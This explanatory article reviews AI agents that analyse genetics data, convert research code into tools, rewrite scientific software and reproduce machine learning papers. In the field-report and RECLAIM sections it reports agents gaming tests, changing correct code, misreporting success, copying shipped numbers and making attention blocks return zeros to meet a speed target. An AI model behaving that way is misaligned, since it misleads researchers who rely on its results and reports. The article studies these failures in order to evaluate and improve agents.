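It proposed several hypotheses, such as that ADHD variants alter gene regulation in particular kinds of brain cell. The users told it to pursue another, that AlphaGenome could identify the causal variants within the study's credible sets. These sets come from fine-mapping, a statistical method that uses the pattern of associations at a locus to estimate how likely each variant is to be causal. A credible set contains enough of the most likely variants to include the causal one with high probability, often 95%, if the method's assumptions hold.

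The agent chose rs1626703 from 209 candidate variants. It lies in an intron (a stretch that the cell normally cuts out of the RNA) of the gene MPHOSPH9. AlphaGenome predicts that the variant makes cells keep one piece of the gene's RNA more often and produce more MPHOSPH9 RNA overall. The quantile scores were 1.000 for splicing and 0.963 for the amount of RNA, both in glutamatergic neurons, the brain's main excitatory cells. The MPHOSPH9 protein helps regulate the growth of cilia, small projections on the cell surface.

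The agent then repeated the search at all 39 loci in two hours. It scored the variants in each credible set for glutamatergic neurons, dropped the genes that don't code for proteins, and ranked the variants by their highest quantile score across signal types. It then wrote a report on the top variant and its target gene at each locus. Miao and colleagues say a manual review would take weeks.

This procedure selects a variant at every locus, even where none of the candidates is the cause. Ranking by the highest AlphaGenome score also discards the fine-mapping probabilities, so a variant with a 1% chance of being the cause can rank above one with a 60% chance. Because the agent scored only glutamatergic neurons, it could not find a variant that acts in another type of cell. These neurons are a reasonable guess for ADHD, but the agent chose them before it had any results.

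Miao and colleagues describe the predicted effect on MPHOSPH9 as specific to glutamatergic neurons. A cell-type-specific effect is harder to predict correctly than a general effect on splicing, because the model also has to be right about the other cell types. *AlphaGenome: a framework for integrated regulatory variant interpretation* notes that tissue-specific splicing remains difficult to predict in some contexts.

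The preprint's abstract describes the result as a "new splicing variant associated with ADHD risk". The association came from the GWAS, and the agent added a predicted mechanism. To test that prediction, a laboratory could change this one letter in human neurons grown from stem cells and measure the splicing and the amount of MPHOSPH9 RNA. Biologists have started to do this kind of follow-up for other genes. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* used the model to predict how variants affect RHD, the gene behind Rh-positive blood, in a cell line where it is active, then tested predictions in the laboratory.

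A successful experiment on MPHOSPH9 would still not establish the link to ADHD. The variant could change the gene's splicing as predicted while a different variant nearby raises the risk of ADHD. Similarly, one variant at the cholesterol locus changes the activity of three genes, but probably only one of them accounts for most of the effect on LDL. Finding that rare variants that damage the MPHOSPH9 protein are more common in people with ADHD would be stronger evidence, much like the Amish variants in SORT1.

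### High scores by chance

An agent that searches many candidates will find some high scores even if none of the candidates is related to the disease. Suppose that N variants are unrelated to the disease and that their scores follow the same distribution as the comparison variants used to compute the quantiles. The expected number scoring above quantile q is then N(1 − q). For 209 candidates and a quantile of 0.99, this is 209 × 0.01, or about two variants for each kind of measurement. If the scores are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.99 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁹, or 88%.

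The RNA score for rs1626703 is unremarkable, since about eight of 209 unrelated variants would exceed 0.963. The splicing score is more impressive, because a printed value of 1.000 means at least 0.9995, and on a single measurement only 0.1 variants out of 209 would be expected to reach that by chance.

However, the agent ranked variants by their best score across several kinds of signal. AlphaGenome predicts 11 kinds, and an agent that used them all would be choosing from 2,299 scores. About 1.1 of these would reach 0.9995 by chance, and if the scores were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 68%. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.99998, and three decimals are too few to tell whether the score for rs1626703 meets it.

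The 88% and 68% assume that the variants are independent, though the expected count does not. Neighbouring variants often have similar scores because they fall in the same regulatory region. The 11 kinds of signal also overlap, which lowers the chance of a false alarm. However, variants in a credible set aren't typical of the genome, because GWAS loci tend to lie near genes and in active regions, where high scores are probably more common than among the comparison variants.

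*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* measured whether each of 166 variants changed how strongly a piece of DNA switched on a gene in lung cells. The researchers then ran AlphaGenome and counted the variants with a quantile score beyond 0.99 on at least one signal. These included 18 of the 29 variants that had a measured effect (62%), but also 64 of the 137 that had none (47%). A variant with such a score had a 22% chance of showing an effect in the experiment, against 17% for the whole group. Such a score was therefore weak evidence of the effect the researchers were looking for, though some of the 64 may have real effects that this experiment could not detect, for instance on splicing.

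This problem grows with the number of variants that users can search. In September 2026 Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) made predictions available for 9 billion variants, every possible single-letter change in the human genome. If the comparison variants are typical, about 180,000 of these would score above 0.99998 on any one measurement.

Some researchers avoid the problem by narrowing the list before they run AlphaGenome. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, scored only five variants. At least three of four fine-mapping methods had given each one a better than even chance of being the cause. The reported probabilities run from 0.75 to 1.0, and if they are accurate, fewer than one of the five should be wrong on average. *From Germline Variants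 to Tumor Outcome*, on colorectal cancer, ran AlphaGenome only for genes that two statistical methods both supported. It also checked that the scores in gut tissue agreed with the average over all tissues.

An agent could do the same. It could also run its whole procedure on equally large sets of variants from loci with no link to ADHD. If its reports on those loci were just as persuasive, its reports on the ADHD loci would deserve little weight.

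### Psoriasis: joining three studies

Antipov describes a third analysis, from the September 2026 version of the Paper2Agent paper. The system combined methods and data from three studies to find the gene through which a variant might raise the risk of psoriasis. The nearest gene is often the wrong one. In Michigan Medicine's *Study doubles number of genetic signals for psoriasis*, the researcher James Elder explains that DNA folds into loops, so a regulatory variant can be next to one gene in space and next to another along the strand.

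The AI proposed ten approaches, and a person chose an analysis of correlations. GPR137 then ranked as the most likely gene under certain conditions of cell activation. Antipov reports that the authors regard this as an example of a new way to analyse data, not as proof that the gene is a cause.

That caution is sensible because correlations are especially hard to interpret in activated cells. Activation switches on many genes at once, so two of them can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. The restriction to certain conditions raises the selection problem again. An analysis of 20 genes under five conditions would make 100 comparisons, and about five would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

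Having a person choose the analysis helps here if they choose before seeing any results. Ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, and a user who ran all ten and reported the best one would face that risk. Choosing one in advance avoids it, but then the reader doesn't learn whether the other nine would name a different gene. Since agents make extra analyses easy to run, the user could run all ten and report how many name GPR137.

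AIthropology Lab's *When knowledge starts to act* (2026) notes that Paper2Agent still needs human judgment to choose the direction of research and weigh the evidence. In this example the person supplied that judgment at one of many steps, and an error at any other step could have led to a different gene.

### Errors along a chain

Natasha Latysheva, one of AlphaGenome's developers, says in a Google DeepMind essay that agents "aren't fully reliable yet", but she expects scientists to move from doing analyses by hand to directing agents. A scientist who directs an agent sees fewer intermediate results, so it matters how quickly small errors accumulate.

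If each of an analysis's k steps is right with probability p, and an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, then every step is right with probability pᵏ. If each step is right 98% of the time, which is close to the AlphaGenome agent's score on tutorial questions, ten steps are all right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. This is closer to a lower limit on the chance of a right answer, because some errors, such as a mislabelled axis, don't affect the conclusion.

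An error that does matter could occur with the cholesterol variant. Mitok and colleagues place it at position 109,817,590 on chromosome 1, while Miao and colleagues place it at 109,274,968. Both are right, because they use different versions of the reference genome, the standard sequence that geneticists use to number positions. If an agent gave the older number to a tool that expects the newer one, the tool would score a position more than 540,000 letters away. The run would still finish normally and produce believable figures.

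The agent could catch about three-quarters of these mistakes with a simple check. The variant changes a G, so the reference genome should have a G at that position. A wrong position would also have a G about a quarter of the time. If the positions in a file of 209 variants were wrong, they would almost never all match by chance, so the check would almost always catch the mistake.

If a check catches a share c of the errors at each step, and the agent corrects every error that it catches, the probability that all steps are right rises to (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ᵏ. With p at 98% and c at 75%, the results are:

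| Steps | All right, no check | All right, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |

An agent that can detect errors but not fix them has to stop when it finds one. A ten-step analysis would still end correctly 82% of the time, but it would stop with a warning 14% of the time and give a wrong answer only 4% of the time, compared with 18% without the check. The user would get fewer results but could trust them much more.

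These figures assume that the check and the step fail for different reasons. Looking up a letter in the reference genome meets that condition fairly well. Asking a language model to review its own choices doesn't, because a model that chose glutamatergic neurons as the right cells for ADHD will probably approve that choice. If half of the errors are mistakes that the checker would also make and never catches, the check catches 37.5% of errors instead of 75%, and the chance of getting all ten steps right falls from 95% to 88%. Paper2Agent's own tests have this weakness to some degree, since one model writes both the tools and the tests. The evidence for rs1626703 has it too, because the splicing and RNA scores both come from AlphaGenome. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments.

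Several steps or results can also share the same error. The agent applied one procedure to all 39 ADHD loci. If each report has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, about two reports will be wrong on average, and all 39 will be right only 14% of the time. If every error instead comes from a fault in the shared procedure, all 39 will be right 95% of the time and all will be wrong the other 5%. The average number of wrong reports is the same in both cases, but a user would need to look for them differently. A geneticist who checked one report closely would have a good chance of finding a fault in the procedure, such as positions from the wrong version of the genome, but would learn very little about a mistake the agent made at only one of the other 38 loci.

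## Converting and rewriting research software: Code2MCP, ToolRosella and the OpenAI field report

Paper2Agent takes the expected outputs for its tests from tutorials, but many research repositories have no tutorial that runs. Code2MCP and ToolRosella need only the code, so they can convert software without worked examples. However, they have no saved outputs to compare their tools with, and the checks they use instead are easier to pass.

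### Code2MCP

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Code2MCP*, present a system of seven agents that takes the address of a GitHub repository and produces an MCP server. The first three agents download the repository, rebuild its software environment and report which functions are worth offering as tools. A generation agent then writes basic tests and a wrapper, a thin layer of code that passes a model's requests to the original functions.

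A run agent executes the tests. If one fails, a review agent reads the error message, the wrapper and the failed test, and plans which blocks of code to change. The generation agent rewrites those blocks, and the run agent runs the tests again. This run, review and fix loop ends when every test passes or the attempts run out. A final agent then packages the server and can prepare a request to add it to the original repository.

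Ouyang and colleagues tested Code2MCP on 50 repositories, five from each of ten fields, using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They counted a conversion as successful if the environment could be rebuilt, the server started and passed validation, and at least three functions picked in advance from the documentation worked when called. Code2MCP successfully converted 32 of the 50 (64%). Of these, 24 passed their tests at the first attempt and the loop fixed the other eight. Mathematics, astronomy and linguistics had the most successes, with four out of five each, and physics had the fewest, with two.

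A main cause is recorded for 17 of the 18 failures. Code2MCP couldn't rebuild the environment for five repositories and misread how to call the functions in four. Three were collections of scripts or interactive programs with little to call, and three had bugs of their own. One conversion failed because of an import error and another because it broke the MCP format.

Code2MCP's success criterion requires only three working functions, so a successful conversion can still include broken tools. Of the 302 tools in the 32 successful servers, 271 passed their tests. For Astropy, a large astronomy library, only five of eight tools passed. Paper2Agent, by contrast, removes a tool that keeps failing.

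Two of the sample tools that Ouyang and colleagues print show that a tool may pass and still be wrong. One uses the algebra library SymPy to compute a Z-transform, an infinite sum that engineers use in signal processing. If SymPy stops with an error on the infinite sum, the tool adds the terms from 0 to 100 instead and returns that partial sum marked as a success, without a warning.

The other sample comes from the server for ESM, a family of protein models. It calculates a protein's weight and similar properties after deleting every character that isn't one of the 20 standard amino-acid letters. Biologists often keep sequences in FASTA files, which start with a line naming the protein. If an AI model passed in the whole file, the tool would treat most letters of the name as amino acids. The tool returns the sequence it used, so a careful user could notice the mistake. It does the calculation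 with a separate package, Biopython, and never calls ESM.

### ToolRosella

*ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of the Code2MCP researchers, adds a search step and a check on the wrapper. A user can ask a question without naming any software. ToolRosella then searches GitHub, ranks up to 50 repositories mainly by popularity, and uses a language model to judge which are complete and relevant. The agent therefore chooses the method as well as running it, and a popular package may be a poor choice for the user's data.

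The conversion has eight stages: download, analysis, environment, generation, code check, run, review and finish. The code check lists the repository's public functions and classes and confirms that everything the wrapper imports from the repository is on the list. This catches function names that the model made up, but would not catch a wrapper that passes a temperature in the wrong unit. The run stage then starts the server and tests the tools, and any failure goes to review and back to generation.

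Di and colleagues tested it on 122 Python repositories and again required at least three working tools. They compared it with one pass by GPT-5.3-Codex and with human engineers assisted by Codex.

| Method | Repositories converted (of 122) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, one pass | 10 (8.2%) |
| ToolRosella, before repair | 41 (33.6%) |
| ToolRosella, after three rounds of repair | 75 (61.5%) |
| Engineers with Codex | 110 (90.2%) |

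Environment and dependency problems, such as missing packages, caused 61 of the 81 failures before repair. ToolRosella averaged about 7 minutes per repository attempted and the engineers about 32, but the engineers succeeded much more often. Running the converter first and giving its failures to a person would combine the converter's speed with the engineers' higher success rate. Di and colleagues did roughly that to build their pool of 1,580 tools, so the pool includes tools that people finished. The team's 84% success rate on scientific tasks was obtained with this pool and therefore also reflects some human work.

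Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each of those tasks had succeeded, and people reviewed the unclear cases. A model reading an answer can reject an absurd one, but it will often miss a silent error. One case study included a laboratory test. ToolRosella's workflow predicted that a solar-cell material would convert 16% to 19% of the light's energy, and the measured value was 17%, though the test covered only one material.

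The three converters check different things:

| Converter | Does the tool run? | Does it match the code's interface? | Are the numbers right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper2Agent | Yes | Yes, by running the tutorials' calls | Compared with the tutorials' outputs |
| Code2MCP | At least three documented functions | Matches tools to documented functions by name and description | No comparison required |
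| ToolRosella | At least three tools | Confirms that the imported functions exist | No comparison required |

Code2MCP and ToolRosella could fill much of the last column with little extra work. Once the environment works, a converter can call the original function both directly and through the wrapper, then compare the answers. With the Z-transform tool, the direct call would stop with an error while the wrapper returned a sum, revealing the problem.

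### Old and new software on the same input

Equivalence testing means running two programs on the same input and comparing their outputs. Developers rely on it when they rewrite old software, and coding agents have made rewriting much less work. In July 2026, OpenAI and academic and industry partners published *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues. It collects accounts from eight projects that used agents to maintain, speed up or rebuild research software. Much research software needs such work. The report cites a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts, in which 74% failed on their first run in a clean environment.

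| Project | What the agents did | How the team tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2, reads files of genetic variants | Modernised installation and releases | Existing test suite | Maintainers merged it |
| HI.SIM, simulates DNA reads | Small speed-ups | Output identical to the byte | Identical, 31% faster |
| hifiasm, assembles genomes | Speed-ups inside the old program | Same order of reads in the assembly | Same order, 15% faster on human data |
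| MHCflurry, predicts targets for immune cells | Replaced the machine-learning library underneath | Old and new predictions for 315 cases | Agreement within a small tolerance |
| bayesm, statistical models used in marketing | Rewrote selected functions in Rust | Average estimates within 0.25 standard deviations | Passed, but two later extensions had errors |
| rustar-aligner, rebuilds the STAR aligner | Rewrote the program in Rust | Same placement of yeast reads | 99.815% and 99.883% agreement |
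| RustQC, quality checks on RNA data | Merged 15 tools into one | Outputs within a full analysis pipeline | Equivalent numbers, over 60 times faster |
| HelixForge, inserts known mutations into real data | Rebuilt the tool for graphics chips | Requested against observed mutation frequency | Average error of 0.034, down from 0.076 |

Requiring byte-identical output is the strictest of these tests and the easiest to apply. HI.SIM was the only project in which the agent worked without human help after the first prompt. Programs that use random numbers usually can't reproduce output byte for byte, so the bayesm team accepted differences within a set tolerance. The hifiasm test measures quality only indirectly, because two assemblies can put the reads in the same order and still differ in individual DNA letters.

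The teams described their own finished projects, and Li and colleagues did not rerun every benchmark. OpenAI also sells Codex, one of the agents the teams used. The speed-ups therefore deserve more caution than the failures, which neither the teams nor OpenAI had much reason to exaggerate.

### The STAR aligner in Rust

Sequencing machines read RNA in short pieces called reads. An aligner finds where in the genome each read came from, and researchers count the reads in each gene to estimate how active it is. STAR is one of the most widely used aligners, but its active development seems to have stopped. Members of two software communities, scverse and nf-core, therefore used Claude Code to rewrite STAR's more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

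They ran both programs with the same settings on 10,000 yeast reads. Each program mapped about 90% of the reads, and no read mapped in only one of them. scverse's *STAR compatibility* reports 96.5% raw agreement on position. Of the 313 disagreements, 299 were ties, in which a read fits several places equally well and the programs listed different ones first. Excluding ties, the programs agreed on 8,611 of 8,627 reads, which is the 99.815% figure.

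The second figure, 99.883%, is for paired-end data, in which the machine reads both ends of each fragment. The counts published beside it, 16,284 of 16,306, give 99.865%. That was an earlier version's score, so the counts are probably out of date.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports the same result "in 99.815 percent of cases", a figure that excludes ties. Excluding ties is fair when neither placement is better, but a user comparing the two output files from that test would have seen many more differences. According to scverse's *Migrating from STAR*, the default settings now pick the same place as STAR.

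In four of the paired-end alignments where the two programs still disagree, the new program found a better match than STAR. One of its matches had no mismatched letters, while STAR's had six. The developers kept these differences, although they count against the new program in an equivalence test.

The comparison also covered only a few fields of the output. When the team put rustar-aligner into nf-core's standard RNA pipeline, other errors appeared. Quality scores were 33 points too high, which doubled the reported average quality. Missing fields also degraded the gene-activity estimates from Salmon, a program that uses the aligner's output. High agreement on position would not have revealed either error.

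### What 0.185% means for 100 million reads

If 0.185% of reads disagree, 100 million comparable reads (those that map and aren't ties) would include 185,000 disagreements. In the yeast test, about 86% of all reads were comparable, so an experiment with 100 million total reads would have about 160,000 disagreements. For paired-end data, the rate of 0.117% gives 117,000 per 100 million alignments.

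These are rough estimates. The single-end rate comes from only 16 reads, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11% to 0.30%, or 110,000 to 300,000 reads. The human rate could also be quite different, because yeast is an easier case. The human genome is over 200 times larger, with far more repeated stretches and far more genes split into pieces that the aligner has to join up.

The effect of the 185,000 reads depends on where they fall. If the 100 million reads were spread evenly over 20,000 genes, each gene would have 5,000.

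| Where the 185,000 reads fall | Per affected gene | Share of its reads |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 20,000 genes | 9 | 0.2% |
| In 1,000 genes | 185 | 3.7% |
| In 100 genes | 1,850 | 37% |

Random variation in a count is about its square root, so a gene with 5,000 reads would vary by about 71 reads, or 1.4%. Nobody would notice a loss of nine reads. Losing 1,850 would make the gene appear 37% less active. If those reads went to a similar gene that also started with 5,000, the second gene would appear more than twice as active as the first (6,850 reads against 3,150), although the two were equally active.

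The disagreements are also more likely to be concentrated in certain genes than spread evenly. Two aligners disagree because of sequence features such as a long run of one letter or a near-copy elsewhere in the genome, and some genes have many more of these features than others. About 100 of the 313 raw disagreements were ties between copies on different chromosomes, for example in ribosomal RNA genes.

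A concentrated difference does the least harm when a researcher runs every sample through the same program. If the new aligner undercounts a gene by 37% in both patients and healthy people, the ratio between them stays about the same. But if she compares new samples with archived counts from STAR, the gene will seem to have changed. A paper agent that swapped in the faster aligner could easily cause this error, since users will often want to compare their data with the paper's.

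An early development note on rustar-aligner reports a gene-by-gene comparison of counts for the yeast reads. No gene differed in the simplest of the three ways of counting, so most of the 16 disagreements may be too small to move a read to another gene. But only 7,568 reads were counted to genes, little more than one per yeast gene. A full-size human dataset would show whether differences build up in particular genes, which this test couldn't.

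### Agents as judges of their own work

OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the field report, concludes that agents "could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid". The accounts give several examples. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, found that the agent usually knew about small differences in the numbers but declared them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that it could finish. In a data-compression project, the agent wrote tests that passed but weren't valid, and the developer caught the errors by reading the code. When a faulty check raised a false alarm in the HelixForge project, the agents changed correct code.

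Having a second agent review the code helps somewhat. The MHCflurry team had Claude Code and Codex take turns as author and reviewer, and each caught errors that the other missed. But their reviews also led to unnecessary code that contained new bugs, and the new version's numbers came close to the original's only after a person had questioned the agents at length.

In the bayesm project, the agents' first rewrite of HART, a method that predicts people's preferences from their characteristics, was wrong even though its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. For 11 of 14 coefficients, the average was off by more than the tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations, and one was off by 1.20. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can stay high when one set is consistently too small. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a gap of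 0.25 barely matters, because a 95% interval shifted that far still contains 94% of the probability, but one shifted by 1.20 contains only 78%. The agents had replaced a rule that adapts to each coefficient with one fixed number.

The other extension added new samplers, programs that explore the plausible values of a model's parameters in small steps. A sampler should take larger steps for parameters with a wider range, but the agents' code inverted the scale and took smaller ones. In one model the parameters had similar ranges, so the mistake made little difference and the tests passed. In another model, the sampler barely moved the parameter with the widest range.

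Another bug in the samplers also passed the comparison of averages. The team found it with simulation-based calibration, which doesn't require an older program for comparison. The tester draws true parameter values from the model's assumptions, simulates data from them, runs the sampler on that data and records where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws. Over many repetitions, a correct sampler puts the true value at every rank about equally often, but this one didn't. Users of a paper agent could run the same test on any statistical method of this kind, even if its authors published no example outputs.

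## RECLAIM: reproducing machine learning papers with and without the authors' code

The projects in OpenAI's field report all began with working software. Many machine learning papers come with less, either code without the trained model or no code at all. RECLAIM, a 2026 benchmark, measures how well agents reproduce such papers from whatever the authors released. Two older benchmarks cover the extremes, with agents rerunning the authors' code in CORE-Bench and writing all the code themselves in PaperBench.

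### CORE-Bench and PaperBench

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built the tasks in *CORE-Bench* from papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, using only papers whose code they knew would run. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Their own agent scored 60% at the easiest level. At the hardest level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6%, according to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

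*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the top agent had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the hardest level, and several others had missed only one. The tasks needed correcting because the logs of strong agents revealed faults that weaker agents had never got far enough to reach. Fifteen of the old tasks had errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that the authors had saved. The best agents did equally well on 19 further tasks, mostly from physics and engineering.

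*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. It gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, with short clarifications from the authors but no access to the authors' code. The testers then reran each agent's code from a clean start, and a language model graded the work against 8,316 requirements that the researchers had developed with the papers' authors. The best agent met 21.0% of them, weighted by importance. On three of the papers, people with or studying for machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% in 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 26.6%.

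Scores on the full test have since risen but remain below those on CORE-Bench. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, report 33.73% for their system with the GLM-5 model and 29.45% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. They used a newer grading model, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. One full evaluation cost them about $832, which discourages frequent testing.

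Many researchers therefore use a cheaper version, Code-Dev, in which the grader reads the code and nobody runs it. Scores on Code-Dev are far higher. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, reached 73.7%, and *DeepCode* (2025) reports 73.5%. On a three-paper subset, *DeepCode* also reports 75.9%, against 72.4% for the best attempts by PhD students. But code that looks right may not produce the paper's results. Starace and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on the two versions. Hu, Pan and colleagues warn that generated code can run and give plausible results even when the paper's algorithm is missing.

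### One result for each paper

CORE-Bench leaves out papers whose code doesn't run, and PaperBench hides the code even where it exists, so neither measures how well agents reproduce papers as their authors left them. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference into three tiers by what their authors released. The last column of this table gives each tier's share of the 687 NeurIPS papers that the researchers' classifier fully checked. The remaining 10% of those papers had blocked artifacts or reported no experiments.

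| Tier | Released artifacts | What the agent does | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Runs the released model | 33% |
| Retrain | Code and data | Trains the model, then tests it | 44% |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Writes the method from the text | 13% |

For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. One paper presents SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-text model to a new task without the backward calculations that training normally requires. The chosen result is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, after the model has seen 16 labelled examples of each class. SharpZO is in the Run tier, and the experiment should take about four minutes on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

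If the authors state no tolerance, a reproduced number may differ from the published one by up to 5%. For SharpZO, any accuracy from 75.45% to 83.39% would pass. Most of the 100 papers have a target number like SharpZO's. For most of the others, the agent has to beat a stated baseline or reach a stated threshold.

The agent gets the paper's source text, links to the released artifacts, and the result it has to reach. It doesn't get the settings that produced the result, so it has to find them in the paper. It decides how to use a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, which depends on the size of the experiment.

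Because the agent knows the target, it could simply report it, as the agents of Kohler and colleagues often did at first. To catch this, Salunkhe and colleagues rely on an auditor, a separate language model (Claude Sonnet 5) that treats the agent's final report as unverified claims. It traces each number to the command that produced it and checks whether the agent ran the right experiment. It can recalculate a result from saved outputs but never reruns the experiment. The auditor scores the work from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and a serious breach, such as copying a number from the paper, reduces the score to 0.

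Such an audit takes fewer resources than a clean replay but depends on accurate logs. The agents could edit the folder that held their logs, and the researchers had no automatic check for such edits.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's decisions agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls when either side accepts runs the other rejected. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If the people also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 means that both accepted about 60 of the same runs, and each side accepted about 13 that the other did not. The total could then be about right even though the people rejected roughly one in six of the runs the auditor accepted.

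### What the agents reproduced

Salunkhe and colleagues ran four models once on every paper.

| Model | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) | 73 of 400 (18%) |

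Even the best agent failed to reproduce most papers whose authors had released everything. Missing weights made little difference overall, but agents succeeded less than half as often when the code was missing.

The missing code may not explain the whole drop, because the tiers contain different papers. The researchers estimate that the average experiment needs about 4 H100-hours in the Run tier, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Agents did badly on large experiments, succeeding in one of 48 attempts at the 12 papers with the 96-hour budget, and eight of those papers are in the Reimplement tier. Without those 12 papers, the success rates are 23% for Run, 24% or 25% for Retrain, and 12% or 13% for Reimplement, so experiment size accounts for only a little of the gap. Authors who release no code might also describe their methods less fully. Researchers could test this by hiding the code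 of the Run papers and running the same agents on them again.

The agents also left most of their budget unused, with failed runs using 29% of it on average. This is partly because the budgets were generous. Even SharpZO's four-minute experiment came with eight hours. But the agents also used only 1,888 H100-hours, 41% of the about 4,600 that running all 100 experiments once with each model should take. Starace and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 2025, when most models stopped early because they treated the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable.

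These results don't show what the best agents of late 2026 can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost. They also ran all four models in the same simple scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop. This made the comparison fair, but the models might do better in the software that people normally use with them. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of tasks in one scaffold and 94.9% in another.

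The results may also be biased in the opposite direction, because the models are newer than the papers and their training data may include the released code. With one run per paper, the gap between 27 and 23 reproductions is too small to rank the top two models.

### False reports of success

At the end of each run, the agent stated whether it had reproduced the result. Salunkhe and colleagues could read this statement in 359 runs. The agents claimed 128 successes, while the auditor confirmed 73.

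The agents both overreported and underreported their successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the auditor confirmed 27, so it missed at least eight of its own successes. Across the 128 claims of success, at least 63 (49%) were wrong by the auditor's standard.

A run by Qwen3.6-27B shows how such a report can come about. The agent had to reproduce a result for TTPL, a method for planning routes through thousands of points, with an optional feature switched off. The target was a route 3.25% longer than the best one. The released script has a bug that turns the setting "False" into "True", so the feature stayed on. The agent got 2.86% with either setting, which is the paper's figure for the method with the feature on, and correctly worked out why. One step later it wrote that it was running without the feature,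 and it went on to report success.

An agent's stated confidence may not be a reliable sign of whether its answer is right. When Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how sure they were of their answers on CORE-Bench, their average confidence was 32.1%, although they were right 93% of the time. Their confidence was also no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) argues that an agent's final message is not enough evidence that a replication is complete, and presents a workflow that relies on saved records and checks instead.

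### How the runs failed

After the audit, a language model read each run's transcript and gave the run one main label.

| Outcome | Runs (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment but landed outside tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced | 72 |
| Reimplemented without checking the result | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong artifact | 38 |
| Stopped before producing a number | 31 |
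| Got stuck on installing software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Echoed a number shipped with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The table has 72 reproductions instead of 73 because one confirmed run carries the label for measuring the wrong artifact.)

The most common mistake was to write all or part of the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. Most papers make this check easy, because the table with the new method's result usually includes an older baseline too. An agent can build the baseline first and see whether it gets the published number. In one run, MiniMax-M2.7 was trying to reproduce an accuracy of 65.9%, and the paper's baseline reached 61.4%. The agent's baseline reached only 54.21%, a sign that something in its code or data was already wrong. It kept building on that code, and its version of the full method reached 40.82%.

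This mistake accounts for 43 runs by the two weaker models, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and 20 by the two stronger ones.

Measuring the wrong artifact, meaning a different model file, dataset or portion of the data from the one in the target, was no rarer with stronger models. It happened in 21 runs by the two stronger models and 17 by the two weaker ones. The released artifacts can contribute to this error. For seven papers, a model's documentation or configuration file gives a setting that differs from the paper. The current code for TabDPT, a model for tabular data, loads a later model than the one in the paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected this and reproduced the result with an older release. A converter such as Paper2Agent that downloaded the current code could build a paper agent around the later model, and its tests would pass if the tutorials also used that model.

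In the nine runs where the agent copied a result from a file that came with the code, it first ran the right experiment and missed the target, then reported the better number from the file. Comparing the reported number with the paper would never catch this, since the two match. The auditor caught it by comparing the reported number with the one in the run's logs.

Agents sometimes ran the wrong experiment because it was easier. One paper claims that replacing some of a language model's attention blocks with a simpler calculation makes it 1.20 times as fast. MiniMax-M2.7 implemented this faithfully, but its version was too slow. The agent then made the blocks return zeros, which takes almost no time, and the auditor disqualified the run.

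### What the successful runs did

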